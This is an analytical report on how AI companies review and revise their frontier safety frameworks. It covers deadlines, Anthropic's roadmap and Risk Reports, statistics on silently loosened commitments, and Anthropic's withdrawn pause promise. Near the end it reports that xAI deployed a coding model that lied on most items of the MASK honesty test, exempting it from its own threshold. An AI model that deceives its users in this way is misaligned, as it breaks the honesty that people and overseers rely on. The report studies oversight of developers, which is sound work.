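METR found a statement about updating in all five frameworks, but such a statement need not include a date. Even if these companies firmly promised yearly reviews, outsiders could not tell whether they had kept the promise, because an unchanged framework looks the same whether or not anyone has reviewed it. G42's trigger is no easier to check, because outsiders would have to know that a model had reached one of the company's thresholds.

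The age of these texts is somewhat concerning. By September 2026, the four from February 2025 were about 19 months old. If the time horizon of leading models kept doubling every 131 days, as METR estimated for the period since 2023, it grew roughly twentyfold over those months. Not all five companies build frontier models, so some may have had less reason to revise. But it would be lucky if a threshold or test still suited the models after so much change, and readers would benefit from knowing that someone had checked.

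### Deadlines set by other people

Developers have a better record with shared deadlines. At Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish a framework before the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Eight of the twelve developers on Zhu's list have a version dated between 3 and 17 February. Meta, Google DeepMind, G42, Microsoft and Amazon published before the summit opened, although Google DeepMind already had a framework. xAI's draft is dated 10 February, Cohere's framework 11 February, and NVIDIA's 17 February, six days after the summit ended.

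Two developers also issued frameworks shortly before California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and xAI released a new version of its framework on 30 December.

A missed deadline would have been easier to notice here than a missed private review date, because several companies faced these deadlines at once and anyone could see whether a framework existed. Even so, not every company complied. Twenty had signed the Seoul commitments, but METR and Zhu each counted only twelve developers with frameworks.

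A deadline for publishing a framework also does little to get the company to maintain it. Of the eight developers with a version from that fortnight, four (Amazon, Cohere, G42 and NVIDIA) had not issued another by September 2026.

### Anthropic's tests and Risk Reports

Anthropic has no set date for reviewing its policy, but it has set itself several other recurring deadlines. Its record on those helps show what happens when a company can be held to a date.

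Anthropic missed its three-month deadline for evaluations by three days in 2024, and then doubled the interval to six months. In February 2026 it replaced the testing rule, and it now makes its regular assessments in Risk Reports. Microsoft, Naver and Anthropic each began with an interval of less than a year for either discussions or tests, and none of them has kept its original interval. Short intervals may be impractical, or busy companies may relax them before other commitments.

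Anthropic's Risk Reports are due every three to six months, and it issued the first in February 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the next to 14 August, and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) confirms that it was the second. If the first came out with version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February, the interval was 171 days, about ten days under the six-month limit.

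Anthropic's August report covers the period to 15 July, exactly thirty days before publication, which is the longest gap the policy allows. Anthropic lists the coverage dates of Risk Reports among the policy changes it had made since February, so it met the rule in force in August but may not have met the original one.

One interval is not much of a record. The next report is due by the middle of February 2027.

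A report published on time can still miss a problem. Anthropic runs classifiers that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web, it first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on a large body of contractors' conversations. The February report came out in the ninth or tenth month of that lapse, before Anthropic had noticed it. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its regular August report, which also gave it a place to correct its earlier assessment.

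### Anthropic's roadmap goals

The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets more dates that can be checked. Anthropic's archive, *Previous goals* (2026), now lists six of the dated goals as closed.

| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start unconventional security projects | 1 April 2026 | Reported complete on 2 April |
| Write an internal report on keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, three days early |
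| Study the cost of working under extreme security, first phase | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" on time |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; goal retired on 19 October |
| Match the bug bounty with an in-house method | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026, 87 days early |

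Anthropic met four of the six dates to within a day. It moved the deadline for another goal before the original date passed, and finished that goal 138 days after that date. It retired the constitution goal with some of the work undone.

This is a respectable record, though Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met a goal. A goal can count as "broadly achieved" even if parts of it are missing. In the extreme-security study, for example, the company built prototype environments but did not focus on the physical security controls it had originally meant to simulate.

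The penalty for missing a goal is also mild. As Williams and Freund note, Anthropic says that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. This penalty can work only if people can find the dates and the results. Anthropic keeps a dated log of every change to the Roadmap, which makes this possible (Anthropic, 2026). The log also records a clerical error. Until 29 July, the Roadmap gave the deadline for the extreme-security study as 15 September instead of 30 September, so a reader relying on the earlier version might have judged Anthropic late two weeks too soon.

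Anthropic faces several harder deadlines soon. It has promised a policy proposal, due by 15 December 2026, on embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help, and central records of all its critical AI development work. A proposal on the pace of AI development is due on 15 January 2027.

### Reviews that leave no trace

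A developer that reviews its framework and keeps the text usually has nothing to publish, and neither does one that forgets the review.

A new version within the year suggests that a developer kept its promise to review its framework, but the lack of one does not show that the developer broke that promise. The dates alone cannot prove that OpenAI skipped a yearly review, however long it leaves version 2 unchanged.

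Outsiders also can't confirm that a review took place when it is tied to a trigger. In March 2025, Anthropic committed to re-evaluating its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards. It made such a move in May 2025, when it first deployed models behind its biological-weapons classifiers, but it did not publish another version of the policy until February 2026. Anthropic may well have carried out the re-evaluation and found nothing to change, especially since it had revised the higher thresholds in March with stronger safeguards in mind, but an outsider can't establish that it did.

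In the older review systems, institutions avoid this problem by announcing even decisions to change nothing. When the EPA keeps an air quality limit, it publishes that decision, so outsiders can tell when the next review is late. The Bank of Canada and the government sign a new agreement even when the inflation target stays at 2 percent.

Anthropic promised in its Roadmap that within six weeks of finishing the report on customers' data, it would either publish a new goal or announce that it was not setting one. It finished the report on 29 March and announced on 5 May that it would set no goal. Its promise on the pace of AI development similarly requires it to publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one.

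A developer could write its review clause in the same way: "By 31 March each year, we will publish either a revised framework or a statement that we have reviewed this one and kept it." The statement would take only a paragraph, and its absence on 1 April would be as obvious as xAI's missing revision was in May 2025.

### The first yearly reviews under California's law

Since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the natural reading is that the first yearly reviews fall due by 1 January 2027. OpenAI counts its own assessments in this way. Other starting points are possible:

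| If the year starts when | Anthropic's compliance framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| **The law took effect** | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| **The company first published the document** | 19 December 2026 | 28 May 2027 |
| **The company last revised the document** | 24 July 2027 | 28 May 2027 |

None of these dates had passed by the start of December 2026, so it was too early to say that either company had missed its first review under the Act.

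Under the most generous reading, the year would restart at each revision, which would considerably weaken the duty to review the framework yearly. In July, Anthropic revised one threshold in its compliance framework and corrected some terminology. If a change that small counted as the yearly review, a company could keep making small changes to one part of its framework and never have to reconsider the rest.

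Outsiders will probably not learn much on 1 January, because companies have thirty days to publish a material change, and one made that day might not appear until 31 January. If nothing has appeared by then, the company may have reviewed its framework and left it unchanged, made only changes it considered immaterial, or missed the review. The state attorney general would probably have to ask the company for its internal records to find out which.

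## Whether the timing of revisions affects loosening

If regular review protects commitments, a framework that goes a long time without a new version might lose more of them when the developer rewrites it. In *Silent Revision* (revised November 2026), Zhu measured how many commitments each revision loosened and how many of those changes the developer disclosed. Comparing his figures with the version dates shows more loosening after longer gaps, but the pattern disappears if two very short gaps are added. His evidence about disclosure is firmer. Developers' accounts fail to fully identify about two thirds of the changes, and they are less clear about loosening than about tightening.

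### How Zhu counted changes

Zhu broke each framework into commitments, meaning statements that bind the company to a practice, whether firmly ("must") or loosely ("may"). He then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions. In each pair, he looked for the newer version's counterpart to each older commitment and recorded any commitments that were new. This gave him 710 records, 536 for commitments in an older version and 174 for additions.

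A change is material, under Zhu's rules, if it alters at least one of the following:

- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or event that brings it into force
- who has to act
- how firmly the company is bound
- what the company will disclose
- what must follow from a result

He judged firmness by wording, ranking "must" and "will" highest, then "aim to", then "may", and finally recommendations. Replacing "we will notify" with "we may notify" is therefore a material change, while renumbering a section is not.

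Developers materially changed 306 of the older commitments. Zhu classed 230 of them, or 75 percent, as weakened, removed or relocated. A relocated commitment now appears only in another document or in a list of non-binding recommendations. Only eight were relocated, so they barely affect the total.

Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, and this rule matters more. Without those 54 mixed cases, the share falls to 70 percent. Dropping any one company leaves the share between 67 and 78 percent, so no single developer is responsible for the result.

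The 75 percent figure covers only existing commitments that changed, so it does not mean that frameworks became 75 percent weaker. A company could loosen three minor commitments, add ten demanding ones and still have a loosening share of 100 percent. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments, none of which count in its share.

### What the developers' accounts leave out

For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change was announced. If the account named the commitment or its general class but did not say which way it had moved, the change was partially announced. If the account did not mention it even in general terms, the change was silent. He calculated two rates:

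strict silence rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient silence rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Developers published accounts of the changes in eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, including additions, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate counts both partially announced and silent changes, and is 252 ÷ 392, or 64 percent. The lenient rate counts only silent changes, and is 118 ÷ 392, or 30 percent. xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so its readers learned less than any other developer's. Zhu nevertheless left these four out of both rates.

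Anthropic announced only part of a change to its rule for retesting models. Until February 2026, a fourfold rise in effective compute required a full set of tests. When Anthropic replaced the rule, it announced that it would publish Risk Reports every three to six months, but it did not mention that it had dropped the fourfold condition. OpenAI weakened a commitment without announcing it. In its 2023 framework, it promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models. In version 2, it kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and it did not mention the difference in any of the changelog's twelve items.

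On the strict reading, 70 percent of loosened commitments were changed silently, compared with 52 percent of tightened ones. Silent changes were more common among loosened commitments in every revision except Anthropic's in October 2024, or seven of the eight. On the lenient reading, however, the figures are 33 and 30 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers apparently mention the commitments they loosen about as often as the ones they tighten, but are less likely to say whether the loosened ones became stricter or looser. Zhu does not infer that developers are hiding anything, since the staff who write changelogs may be keener to describe new measures.

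These figures depend on many judgements, and Zhu is the only author. A language model from Anthropic's Claude family made the first pass through all 710 records, and he checked 244 of them individually. He later ran the model three more times and re-examined the 249 records on which at least one run disagreed with the existing codes. The strict rate then fell from 67 to 64 percent, and the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent. His earlier finding that itemised changelogs left out less than prose announcements no longer held.

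Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty records, and Zhu measured their agreement with his final codes on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.92 on what had happened to each commitment, but only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced it. The loosening share is therefore more dependable than either silence rate, and the lenient rate is the least dependable of the three. No independent human has coded the sample, and models from one family could share the same mistakes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also wrote the frameworks that contained 117 of the 306 changed commitments.

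Splitting one promise into several also raises the silence rate if the developer announced the change only in general terms. Zhu grouped the changes by framework section and counted a section as announced if the account fully identified at least one change in it. This lowered the strict rate to 49 percent.

### Longer gaps and more loosening

Zhu did not compare loosening with the time between versions, but his tables contain the figures needed to do so. The table below lists his twelve pairs from the shortest gap to the longest, along with Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, which he traced separately as a check.

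| Revision | Gap in days | Loosened, out of commitments changed | Loosened, out of all older commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | 10 | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 42 (2%) |
| Anthropic, 3.0 to 3.1 | 37 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 132 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 43 (2%) |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 181 | 17 of 27 (63%) | 17 of 42 (40%) |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 182 | 24 of 34 (71%) | 24 of 48 (50%) |
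| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 207 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 6 of 39 (15%) |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 230 | 17 of 23 (74%) | 17 of 33 (52%) |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 286 | 56 of 60 (93%) | 56 of 69 (81%) |
| Microsoft, first to second | 358 | 9 of 13 (69%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 392 | 47 of 57 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 428 | 11 of 24 (46%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |
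| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 484 | 30 of 32 (94%) | 30 of 41 (73%) |
| Naver, first to second | 750 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 11 of 17 (65%) |

A rank correlation shows whether the longest gaps tend to go with the highest loosening shares. It is 1 if the two orders match exactly, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The calculation here is not Zhu's. It uses his figures for eleven revisions, leaving out xAI's ten-day pair, whose 100 percent rests on a single commitment, and the Anthropic pair that he traced separately. Each revision has one rank for its gap and another for the share of changed commitments that the developer loosened. If d is the difference between the two ranks and n is the number of revisions, then:

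rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 100, so the correlation is 1 − 600 ÷ 1,320, or about 0.55. If gap and loosening were unrelated and the revisions were independent of one another, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about 8 percent of the time.

The correlation is suggestive but fragile. Adding back either of the two shortest gaps reduces it to 0.19, and adding both reduces it to −0.06. There is therefore no pattern if a revision with one change counts as much as any other.

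The result is different when loosening is measured against all the older commitments, as in the last column of the table. The two revisions made after the shortest gaps loosened very little, and the correlation between gap length and loosening over all thirteen revisions is 0.71. But a developer that waits longer has more time for a major rewrite, which changes more commitments in both directions. A company that made four small revisions over the same period could end up loosening just as many. The higher correlation is mostly due to big rewrites tending to follow long gaps, so it is weak evidence about whether a developer would keep more of its commitments if it reviewed them more often.

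The revisions are not independent either. Seven companies produced all thirteen, and three of the four shortest gaps belong to xAI. If each company counts once in the eleven-revision comparison, with its average gap and its combined loosening share, the correlation drops to 0.39. Differences within companies are also hard to explain by time. Google DeepMind's two gaps differed by only 23 days, yet it loosened 74 percent of the commitments it changed in one revision and 38 percent in the other. Anthropic loosened a smaller share after its longer gap.

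The table also omits most of the shortest gaps between versions. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but Zhu traced only one of them, because a redline shows every change and so none counts as silent by his definition. The other four came 27 to 44 days after the previous version. METR's *Published company policies*, an independent index, lists two versions in April 2026 and another in May, which confirms how close together they were. Including these revisions would weaken the correlation further if they mostly loosened commitments, as the traced one did, and strengthen it if they mostly tightened them.

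### Scheduled and ad hoc revisions

Even if the time between revisions were reliably linked to loosening, that would not settle whether developers should review their frameworks on a fixed cycle, because ad hoc revisions can come close together and scheduled ones can be far apart. It would be more useful to compare revisions that followed a scheduled review with those that did not.

Only one of the thirteen revisions clearly coincided with a review date. Microsoft issued its second framework a week before its second six-monthly discussion was due. The new framework loosened 9 of the 13 commitments it changed, including the review interval itself. One would expect this if a company waits for a review before dropping a promise that has become a lasting burden, but a single case can't show that this was the reason.

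Google DeepMind's version 3.1 is the next best candidate for a scheduled revision. By then the company had promised to review its framework every year and to update it sooner if it had reason to. It released version 3.1 five months before the yearly deadline, so it could have been following either promise.

The answer depends heavily on how one classifies that revision. If both revisions count as scheduled, the two companies loosened 15 of the 29 commitments they changed in them (52 percent), compared with 78 percent in the other revisions, so scheduling appears to have a sizeable benefit. If only Microsoft's counts, the figures are 69 and 75 percent, and most of that apparent benefit disappears.

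Other revisions fit neither category well. xAI's August 2025 version appears to have been a scheduled revision that arrived three months late. Anthropic's first major revision followed a review of the policy's first year, but no deadline required that review.

Legal deadlines complicate the comparison further. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A company that had never promised a review might therefore have revised its framework to meet a legal deadline. Whatever the company's own review schedule, the new text could be looser because it had to be rewritten for lawyers, or stricter because the law required it.

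Zhu's pairs also include no clear case of a revision that followed a trigger. When Zhu assembled his collection, OpenAI had not yet published the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework that Constantin reported. That rewrite will be the first version OpenAI has written since promising yearly reviews, but it won't be a clean test of scheduled reviews, because the attack on Hugging Face would probably have forced a rewrite with or without them.

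No developer has produced the record needed for a fair comparison. It would have to cover several scheduled and several ad hoc revisions by the same company, with the scheduled review dates announced in advance. It would also have to include reviews that ended without a change, because commitments survived those reviews and omitting them would make scheduled reviews look worse than they are.

### Whether outsiders can see the change

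Another view is that the timing of a revision matters less than whether anyone can see what the developer changed. The unexplained changes that Stelling and colleagues found in xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks support this view.

In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having external red teams (outside testers who try to defeat the safeguards) examine its work. In August it said only that it "may" give such teams and government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but now said that it "may" do so.

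Google DeepMind made similar changes. In version 2.0, it said that it "will" update its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) through further testing and new threat analysis. In version 3.0, they "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and merged two cybersecurity thresholds that had numerical benchmarks into one shared definition that has none. It dropped "e.g. 2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, so readers can no longer tell even roughly how much acceleration would count. According to Zhu, the company announced that it had "sharpened" its threshold definitions.

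Stelling and colleagues lowered both companies' scores for these changes. They treated timing as secondary, noting that unexplained changes matter more when they come close to a high-stakes deployment. Readers can use dates to decide which changes to examine most closely, but only if they know the text has changed.

They contrasted these revisions with version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, for which the company published extensive reasons. Zhu found that Anthropic's account, though about 14,300 words long, fully identified only 28 of the 86 material changes. It did not mention, for instance, that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to keep a list of capabilities that needed significant investigation and might require stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's 358-word account of version 3.1 of its framework identified 14 of 27 changes.

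Dividing an account into items doesn't guarantee completeness either. Microsoft and Google DeepMind each published six items for their 2026 revisions, but Microsoft's identified only 3 of 21 material changes. A review date evidently did not ensure a candid account. Of the eight revisions, these two are the most likely to have been scheduled, yet Microsoft's has the highest strict silence rate, at 86 percent, and Google DeepMind's has the lowest, at 48 percent.

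Companies also loosen commitments openly, so making revisions visible would inform the public without preventing the loosening. Meta stated in its changelog that it had changed the consequence of reaching its High threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." Anthropic loosened all four of the older commitments it changed in version 3.1, and its redline showed every change. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article in a newsletter on AI policy, treats Anthropic's rewriting of its own policy as a failure that current laws can't address.

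Companies may have dropped some plans to loosen their frameworks because they would have had to explain them. Those plans don't appear in the published versions, so the published versions can't show that disclosure has no effect. Nobody has measured how often companies drop plans for this reason.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law require a developer to list each material change to a commitment, and whether the change tightens or loosens it, in a form readers can check against the text. He argues that neither California's law nor the European code requires such a list.

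A hypothetical developer that doubles the interval between its biological-risk tests might write in a justification, "We have updated our testing schedule to allow for more thorough work." In an entry under Zhu's duty, it would write, "Full biological-risk tests: maximum interval extended from two months to four. Looser." The developer could still give its reasons, but readers would no longer have to find the change themselves.

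California's experience so far gives some support for asking for more than a justification. Zhu divided the eight revisions that came with an account at 1 January 2026, when the state's duty took effect:

| | Before 2026 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Revisions with an account** | 3 | 5 |
| **Strict silence rate** | 60% | 67% |
| **Lenient silence rate** | 23% | 35% |
| **Loosening share, including xAI's revisions** | 78% | 72% |

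Silence did not decrease, but we can't conclude that the law increased it. The set of companies that revised their frameworks differed between the two periods, and the rates for the two companies in both periods changed in opposite directions. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56 to 67 percent, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75 to 48 percent.

The duty may not have applied to all of these documents. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so the comparison of revisions before and after January 2026 includes a rewrite of a voluntary policy. Without that rewrite, the strict rate is still 67 percent, since 102 of the 153 material changes in the remaining four revisions were not fully announced.

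Anthropic's compliance framework also shows how a developer could publish a changelog without telling readers much. In the entry for March 2026, the company says it revised its risk tiers in all four risk categories to fit its evolving understanding of threats, but not whether any change loosened or tightened them. Anthropic has also withdrawn the three earlier versions from the website where it publishes the framework, so readers can't find out by comparing the texts. A duty to list changes should therefore include a duty to keep old versions available.

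Zhu considers a redline sufficient because it shows every edit automatically, but his own check suggests that it should come with a list of the changes. The redline for version 3.1 marked all five material changes, but for two of them Anthropic did not publicly state whether the commitment had become stricter or looser. One concerned how the company uses internal feedback on Risk Reports, and the other which models it compares when deciding whether an internal model belongs in a report. A reader who knew the policy well could probably work out the direction, but someone reading it for the first time might not.

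The developer would also have to decide which changes were material, and it could leave out any it preferred not to discuss. Publishing both a redline and a list would make this harder, because readers could look for marked passages that had no entry in the list. This would take little extra work, since the company's lawyers have presumably compared the two texts already.

### Whether the duty needs a calendar

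A duty to list changes would work for most purposes without a review schedule. The duty applies when the text changes, and the list is just as informative whether leadership chose the revision date last week or a year ago. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions without having a review date, while Microsoft had a review date and identified few of its changes.

The duty could even provide some of the restraint expected from a fixed cycle. In the worked example on fixed cycles, a developer that revised ad hoc dropped its promise because it would lose 3 units from damage to its reputation but 5 units from keeping the promise. If a clear list drew enough attention to raise the damage to 6, the developer would keep the promise even without a fixed cycle. This assumes that people read the list and care about it. Known dates make people more likely to read it, but specialist monitors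 can also help. The Midas Project, a non-profit, has tracked the policy documents of sixteen companies for unannounced edits since 2024.

Scheduled reviews matter more when a developer leaves its framework unchanged. Five developers had never issued a second version, so a duty to list changes would have required nothing of them, however outdated their frameworks became. Only a duty to review the text and publish the result would require them to act.

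If a developer published a list each year comparing its current text with the one in force twelve months earlier, readers could also see loosening that comes in small steps. Suppose the developer extends its testing interval from two months to three in February, to four in June, and to six in October. A reader who saw only the October list of changes would learn that the interval had grown by half, but the yearly list would show that it had tripled since January. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so its readers would find such a list useful.

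Neither the duty to list changes nor a review schedule automatically covers changes in practice. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it now considered it responsible to train its frontier models without live internet access. If OpenAI never wrote that measure into its framework and later relaxed it, it would have no change to list. A review could reveal the relaxation if the developer had to report important differences between its practice and its published rules.

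xAI's treatment of its honesty threshold shows why this matters for loosening. Model Republic reports that xAI's framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week after publishing that rule, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. In June 2026, Zhu found, the company replaced the number with a general statement about acceptable risk and published no account of the change.

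A duty to list changes would have required xAI to disclose the removal of the threshold in June 2026. It would not have covered the exception for the coding model, because the framework's text had not changed. A yearly review would have covered the exception only if xAI had to report cases where it had decided a rule did not apply.

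## What developers learned from use, and when they changed the text

To judge whether a developer learned from a rule's use or is just making an excuse for changing it, a reader needs to know when the rule first caused trouble, when the developer noticed, and when it changed the text. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough to reconstruct most of this for a handful of revisions. Anthropic chose when to make each of its revisions, and OpenAI acted after an incident and an alarming test result. None of these revisions happened because a scheduled review was due.

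### Anthropic's first year

Anthropic replaced its first policy in October 2024, after working under it for about thirteen months. The company listed four ways it had not followed its own rules to the letter.

| What the first policy required | What Anthropic did | How it resolved the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests every three months | Finished the latest round three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
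| Specified placeholder tests of autonomy | Replaced them, arguably without the policy revision this required | Removed the ambiguity from the text |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | Left out some basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts | Began tracking such gaps |
| Tests with a safety margin, so that a model scaled up sixfold would still be below the threshold | Did not design the tests in one area to establish the margin | Dropped the number and asked for informal estimates |

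In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule to match its practice. It changed its practice only in the case of the missing techniques. The three rule changes look like loosening, but they would also be expected if the rules were written before anyone had tried to follow them.

The techniques missing from Anthropic's tests are the best evidence that the company had learned something about the three-month testing interval. Anthropic says an internal report on its models' abilities discloses these gaps, so it had a record of weak testing apart from its announcement. In the policy's changelog, it adds that the three-month cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic doesn't say when it wrote the report, or that haste caused these gaps.

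Anthropic still required a full set of tests before the six months were up if effective compute rose fourfold, which kept some protection against a sudden jump in ability. It also made a new commitment to report on what its models could do and how well its safeguards worked.

The change can be read as a loosening because a few days' grace would have covered the late round of testing. Anthropic never published dated complaints from its testers or a comparison of its tests before and after the change, either of which would help settle the question. On the public evidence, Anthropic probably did learn that its testers were rushed, but then relaxed the rule more than it needed to in order to fix that.

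The sixfold margin required Anthropic to predict how a larger model would do on the same tests, and Anthropic found that its methods could not do this with any confidence. Replacing the number with an informal estimate was honest, but it is hard to imagine how a company could break the new rule. Anthropic said that numerical predictions might become necessary in future, but it did not promise to restore the margin once such predictions became possible.

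Other changes in version 2.0 did not come from use. Under the first policy, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would have needed stronger safeguards. Since October 2024, that ability has required only further tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold while it was still working out what the danger was, and that it now believed stronger safeguards were unnecessary at that level. It may be right, but it cited no test result or incident. Even if the longer interval reflects a lesson from use, that is no reason to assume everything else in the revision does.

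### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It had specified the safeguards for the nearer levels of danger but left those for later levels mostly undefined. When it withdrew the promise in version 3.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic said that experience had revealed two faults in the old design.

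One lesson was that it was not always clear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of its quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Anthropic was having similar trouble ruling out that its models had reached its lower threshold for automated research.

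The old policy still worked inside Anthropic despite this ambiguity. By Anthropic's own account, when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards anyway. But the ambiguity weakened its ability to persuade governments and other developers to act, because it could not tell them that a model had definitely crossed a threshold. Ambiguity is therefore a good reason to rewrite a threshold, but a weak reason to remove the requirements that crossing it triggers.

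The more serious fault is that some of the later safeguards may be impossible for any single company to put in place. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting model weights from the most capable states. RAND considered its highest security standard "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time it needed them, but they had moved slowly. Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

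Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for it to achieve alone. It still kept the promise in its framework for 29 months, through two major versions. In that time it learned mainly that governments would not act when expected, and it did not learn this from any single event.

Critics reply persuasively that a promise to pause is useful only when pausing is expensive. Anthropic kept its promise while it could build the required safeguards at reasonable cost, and withdrew it before reaching the levels where it might have had to stop. Its main argument for withdrawing it, that a developer that pauses alone lets less careful ones set the pace, applied equally in 2023.

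An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some readers to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". The employee answered that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the policy was more binding.

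Anthropic's warning that it could change its promises is a fair defence against a charge of deceit, but it doesn't justify the change. A better defence is that Anthropic changed the rule before it had to choose whether to follow it. In version 3.0, it said that the situation it feared, in which it would have to stop while careless rivals carried on, had "not yet arisen". How much credit Anthropic deserves for this depends on how close it was to facing that choice, and the trouble it was already having with the research threshold suggests that it was fairly close.

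No one yet knows whether one developer pausing alone would make the world less safe. Anthropic delayed training its next model by about six weeks in late 2026, but the delay was short, and OpenAI was also pausing some training and holding back a model.

Anthropic kept a duty to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The duty applies once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its automated-research threshold.

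- **If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model,** it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument,** it will delay as needed until it matches their precautions.

Neither covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the case Anthropic thought likely enough to prepare for. The company now has no duty to stop in such a race.

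In return, Anthropic committed to the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, which Williams and Freund thought valuable for transparency. It also promised that its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the danger of other developers' models to justify going ahead. The approval requirement is a real check, but mostly on an argument that Anthropic could rarely have used under the old promise.

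### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic then revised the new policy four times in a little over four months. According to the changelog that Anthropic attaches to the policy, it made these main changes:

| Version | What Anthropic changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **3.1, 2 April 2026** | Tied the research threshold to the pace of AI progress; changed how it uses internal feedback on Risk Reports; stated that it may pause whenever it thinks fit | Settled an ambiguity in favour of the narrower reading; created no new duty to pause |
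| **3.2, 29 April** | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers; promised the Trust regular briefings | Tighter |
| **3.3, 26 May** | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons; changed when it must analyse a model between Risk Reports | Mixed |
| **3.4, 8 July** | Narrowed the research threshold; limited who must see fully unredacted reports; let reports describe the position up to 30 days before publication; promised to disclose every redaction; let several outside reviewers divide a report between them | Mixed |

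Having complained in version 3.0 that its old thresholds were ambiguous, Anthropic had to repair the new research threshold twice. It admitted in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model now crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other route is a "dramatic acceleration", which requires that

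pace of progress ≥ 2 × the larger of (pace expected without AI's help, fastest sustained pace before AI helped much)

and that automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling. The pace can be one that Anthropic observes or one that it expects. Doubling it means fitting two ordinary years into one. If an ordinary year multiplied effective compute by nine, a year at the threshold would multiply it by 81.

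Under the July revision, a model does not cross the threshold if AI only makes up for a slowdown in progress. Suppose that progress ran at 1 unit a year before AI helped, would have fallen to 0.5 without AI, and stays at 1 because of it. AI has doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that steady progress is not a sign of the runaway acceleration the threshold is supposed to detect. The reasoning is coherent, and it also means that fewer situations count as crossing the threshold.

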